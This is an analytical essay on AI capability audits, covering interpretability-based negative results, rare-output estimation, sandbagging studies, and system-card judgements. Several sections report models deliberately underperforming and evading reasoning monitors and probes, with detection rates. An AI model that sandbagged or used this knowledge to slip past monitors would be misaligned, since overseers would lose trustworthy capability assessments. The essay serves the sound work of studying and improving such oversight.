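Suppose an auditor reads a model's activations on 2,000 questions about computer security and finds no feature related to breaking into computers. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, the auditor has to accept four premises:

1. Some of the questions called on the ability.
2. A model that uses the ability also uses a feature that stands for some part of it.
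3. The auditor's method detects that feature.
4. The auditor recognises the feature in the results.

An audit may find no sign of an ability because its questions never required the model to use it. A model can explain what a firewall does without planning how to get past one, and it can refuse a request without working out the answer.

There may also be no feature that represents the ability. Smith, whose essay questioned the strong feature hypothesis, gives the example of bacteria, which behave as if they aimed to leave as many descendants as possible. This behavior comes from many separate reactions to their surroundings, and nothing inside a bacterium represents the aim. Skill at breaking into computers could similarly consist of many habits that are also useful in ordinary programming.

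Even if a feature exists, the method may miss it. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had no features for about a dozen London boroughs that the model could name. The auditor may also see the feature and ignore it. Smith points out that a program that repeats a step needs a counter, and that a model might have a feature that does the same job. That feature would correspond to nothing in the text the model reads or writes, so an auditor who labels features by looking at text would probably dismiss it as noise.

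Small doubts about each of the four premises compound. If each premise has an 88% chance of being true when the earlier ones are, the audit will detect the ability in about 60% of the models that have it, because 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60. If each has a 56% chance, the audit will detect it in only about 10%.

### How far a clean result lowers the probability

The table uses invented figures to show how much these detection rates matter. An auditor examines 1,000 models, 100 of which have a dangerous ability. The audit raises a false alarm for 5% of the 900 models without the ability, so the other 855 get a clean result.

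| Detection rate | Clean results, with the ability | Clean results, without it | Chance that a model with a clean result has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |
| 60% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

Before the audit, each model had a 10% chance of having the ability. A clean result from an audit that detects 10% of real cases barely changes this. In general,

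odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When the two rates are equal, as in the first row, the audit provides no information. The false-alarm rate otherwise has little effect on a clean result. Raising it from 5% to 20% changes the 4.5% in the table only to 5.3%.

A second clean audit helps only if it could catch what the first one missed. If the two audits are independent and each has a 60% detection rate, the second lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 4.5% to 1.9%. The probability stays at 4.5% if the second audit uses the same prompts and dictionary as the first and so gives the same results.

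Auditors rarely know how often their methods would detect a real ability. They can measure a detection rate on model organisms, but implanted traits may be easier to find than natural ones. If so, an auditor who relies on that rate would trust a clean result too much.

### Bounds on rare behavior

Sampling a model's outputs gives a more exact negative result. If a behavior has probability p on each prompt, the chance that none of n independent prompts produces it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An auditor who sees no dangerous output in 10,000 prompts can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million such prompts a day could still produce 30,000 dangerous outputs in that time.

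The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every dangerous output. If the auditor catches only a fraction r of them, the limit rises to 3/(rn). With 10,000 prompts, a catch rate of 10% would raise it from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. The limit also applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the sample. A unit that fires only on a secret password may almost never fire for ordinary users but fire every time for people who know the password.

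An auditor would need about 3 billion prompts to establish by sampling that a rate is below one in a billion. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods that need less compute. They fixed a source of inputs, such as Spanish text, and estimated how often the model would give a particular token the highest probability.

Some methods search for inputs that produce the target token, then correct for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than it naturally is, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. Others work with activations, and one of them splits each activation into a component in the direction of the target token and a remainder, then pairs every component with every remainder. A thousand activations give a million combinations, some of which may rank the target token first even if none of the original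 activations did.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no suitable input, so they gave an estimate of zero. The pairing method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they may not be.

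Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It could split a one-in-a-billion event into nine stages, with one in ten candidates passing each. At each stage, it discards the activations that score too low for the target token and generates variations on the rest. It draws these variations from an approximation of the model's real activations, so a poor approximation makes the estimate wrong.

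When errors in both directions counted about equally, this method beat the pairing method in one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched it in a two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, the pairing method could do better because its errors were overestimates. An auditor looking for dangerous behavior would often prefer to overestimate.

In Wu and Hilton's comparisons, the input searches had done better on average than the pairing method. But Parulekar and Liu note that the scoring first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have. All these experiments concern single tokens in very small models. A cyberattack may take thousands of tokens, and nobody knows in advance what inputs an attacker will choose.

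### Making models safe by listing their features

A complete list of a model's features would seem to avoid the problem of untested inputs, because auditors could check a finite list and confirm that it contained nothing dangerous. Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed this approach in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

Auditors would not know when their list of features was complete. A dictionary can keep growing until it has one entry for every activation in its training data, when it reconstructs the data perfectly but explains nothing. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name, which is the opposite of a number system. If models had a definite set of features, the reconstruction error might change abruptly once a dictionary was large enough to hold them all. Smith knew of no such change, even in toy models.

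A complete list of features could still omit the danger, because it would not include every combination of harmless features or anything the model does without representing it. A bacterium, for example, acts in ways that produce descendants without representing that goal.

Smith therefore distinguishes between using features to prove that a model has a capability and using them to guarantee that it doesn't. A single feature that the model uses to plan attacks proves that it can represent such plans, even if the list of features is incomplete. To guarantee that the model has no such plans, the list must include everything relevant, and the model must represent everything relevant in terms people can understand. A longer list still makes a clean result more informative, because each added relevant feature raises the detection rate.

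### Concealed abilities and unused ones

A model may also fail a test by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. It may work out the right answer but give a wrong one, or it may never work on the question at all, and these two cases leave different evidence.

Psychologists have a test for people who may be feigning a mental impairment. As *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains, someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions will score near chance, so a much lower score suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them. For example, someone who guesses on ten true-or-false questions will get all ten wrong only about once in 1,000 attempts.

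When researchers told small language models to underperform, the models instead tended to choose answers by position. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes one case in which Llama 3 8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. A model can choose by position without working out the correct answer, so its activations need not contain that answer. The lopsided choices would suggest to an auditor that the model was not trying, but would not show how well it could have done.

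If a model works out an answer and withholds it, a probe or the Jacobian lens may find the answer in its activations. If the model never works on the question, the auditor can at most find whatever prevented it. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) looked for the layers where this prevention occurs. It compared 48 underperforming versions of three open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, with their underperformance switched on and off. Interventions at layers chosen using one set of science questions recovered performance about equally well on another set. This comparison is much harder for a real model because the auditor usually has no version known to be performing to its full ability.

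### The auditing game on underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes the game in which auditors could not reliably identify underperforming models. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. The auditors also had to say on which tests each of the five models was underperforming.

Two of the models were underperforming, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on hacking exercises. The researchers had locked both with passwords, so they could confirm that the abilities were still there. The other three were honest, but the opposing team had given two of them odd habits to mislead the auditors, such as using too many double negatives.

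In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, they had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was underperforming.

| Model | Actual behavior | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
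| Oak | Underperforms on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They would have got three right by calling every model honest. The scoring rules probably made their estimates more extreme, because winning required an estimate of at least 90% for an underperforming model and at most 50% for an honest one.

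After the first phase, the auditors wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They already had evidence against this conclusion. They had trained linear probes to tell whether a model had been told to play an honest or a dishonest character, and the probes gave high readings for deception on Cedar across many tests, more consistently than on any other model. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to act on them. On Oak, the probes did not indicate more deception when the model was underperforming than when it had its password.

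Reading the models' answers produced many false alarms. The auditors found Yew's behavior suspicious, even though it was a copy of a small Llama model they knew to be honest, with extra layers that did nothing. Changing the prompts did not help much either, because honest models often improved as much as Cedar did, sometimes in response to unrelated text.

Fine-tuning worked better. After training on a single correct solution to a test, Cedar did better on that test than it had with its password. The same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 percentage points, but the auditors ran out of time to try it. They had instead trained Oak on reasoning and programming problems, seen no improvement in hacking, and classified it as honest. The lack of improvement misled them because the training examples did not require the hidden ability.

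Fine-tuning also improved some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could copy the winning moves.

After the game, when they knew which models were underperforming, the researchers tried other methods. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for programming errors, hedging and refusal in Cedar and Oak. But in the original Llama 3.3 70B, which was honest, the most active feature on the tests was about refusing unethical requests, though none of its answers explicitly refused. An auditor could easily have suspected that model too. Adding random noise to the weights can disrupt underperformance, but it raised the best score by only about 9% on average when models were underperforming,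 compared with 4% when they were not.

An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to detect underperformance. They can train the model on a correct solution and use its new score, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for the short term. But someone must be able to write that solution, and the method may work less well on a model that underperforms without having been trained to than on one trained to underperform unless given a password. The study's final game also had only two underperforming models, both made from the same Llama model.

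Later work gives more reason to be cautious about probes. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that probes flagged 99% of examples from harmless fine-tuned models. Probes trained with better controls met the researchers' standard on only one of five new training runs. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also describes probe-based detection as varying between models and generalising poorly across types of deception.

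The AI Security Institute searched its past tests of many models for overt signs of underperformance. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that the search found none, although some models had shown awareness of the test or avoided the task without openly refusing. Cedar's answers gave no sign of underperformance either, so this search cannot rule out the less obvious kind.

### Conditions that favor a negative result

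An audit that finds nothing is most informative when the model is trying to do a task that requires deliberate reasoning. Such reasoning seems to depend on the J-space, so if the model succeeds, some of its intermediate steps should be detectable there with the Jacobian lens.

A training experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* supports this link. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Although the training covered only these reflections, the model's behavior also improved when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement.

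An auditor could apply this to an exercise in which a model has to find a password on one test computer in order to enter another:

1. Fine-tune the model on a correct solution to a similar exercise, to make a real attempt more likely.
2. Give it easier exercises that it can solve, and record how often the lens shows the expected steps.
3. Give it the hard exercise, and read the lens throughout the attempt.

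Suppose the lens shows the expected steps in 95 of 100 easy exercises, but the model fails the hard exercise and the lens shows none of the steps for it. The auditor can then use a 95% detection rate, measured on a closely related task. With the invented prior and false-alarm rate used earlier, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 10% to about 0.6%. That estimate would be too low if the hard exercise relied on concepts that the lens cannot express as single tokens, or if the skill had become automatic through practice and bypassed the J-space.

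When a task needs written reasoning, an auditor can make a similar argument without looking at activations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while writing software. OpenAI chose problems that take the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to all its reasoning and actions always detected the mathematics. If such a monitor detects no work of this kind, the model probably did not do any.

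Models now need written reasoning for fewer tasks. The AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing anything down, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of the competition problems that take a human 3.6 minutes, and Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems during training. A model may therefore leave no written record of its reasoning on a task that its predecessor worked through in writing.

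### How developers judge that a capability is absent

Before releasing a model, developers usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. In the card for Astra, OpenAI treats the model as able to help novices create known biological threats, which it calls the High level. OpenAI concludes that Astra is below the Critical level, which includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. This conclusion relies on four tests of biological prediction.

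| What the model has to predict | Threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells with different animal receptors | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Which mutations will appear in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 |

OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on the model's potential capabilities, because better prompts, fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more. Only a result above a threshold therefore settles whether the model can reach it. When the result is below, the conclusion depends on how large the gap is and how well the tests represent the danger. The gap is fairly small for the virus shell and larger for the others. OpenAI set three of the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside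 experts, and acknowledges that setting them was difficult.

Refusals could make a model look less capable than it is. For the Critical level, OpenAI therefore also tested a version of Astra trained to help without refusing. This version scored about the same as the ordinary model on three of the four tests. For the High level, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised Astra's score on 60 questions about practical laboratory problems from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold.

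A low score can be ambiguous for other reasons. In a test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Only one would, but the model was not told that. Astra scored 0%, while naming one at random would be right about 20% of the time. The score may therefore partly reflect how many proteins Astra named.

None of these adjustments would correct for deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, the first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught 2.1%. At that rate, no alerts in 10,000 tasks would be compatible with underperformance in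 up to 1.4% of them, compared with 0.03% for a perfect monitor.

OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they do not suggest that its biology scores were false, but they do mean that OpenAI could not use a lack of alerts to show that the scores were genuine. The judgement about biology does not depend on which features were active in the model, and OpenAI is still investigating activation monitoring as an alternative.

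Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability, the highest level, from preliminary tests. The system card later concluded that the model had reached that level.

Anthropic also relies on comparisons with its other models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model does not exceed the abilities of the company's larger models. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It judged Opus 5 comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in this area and not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. These comparisons are only as reliable as the assessment of the stronger model. If Anthropic had underestimated Mythos 5, it could have underestimated Opus 5 in the same way.

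Anthropic reports that its monitoring of the later Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging. How much this lowers the probability of sandbagging depends on the share of real cases the monitoring would have caught.
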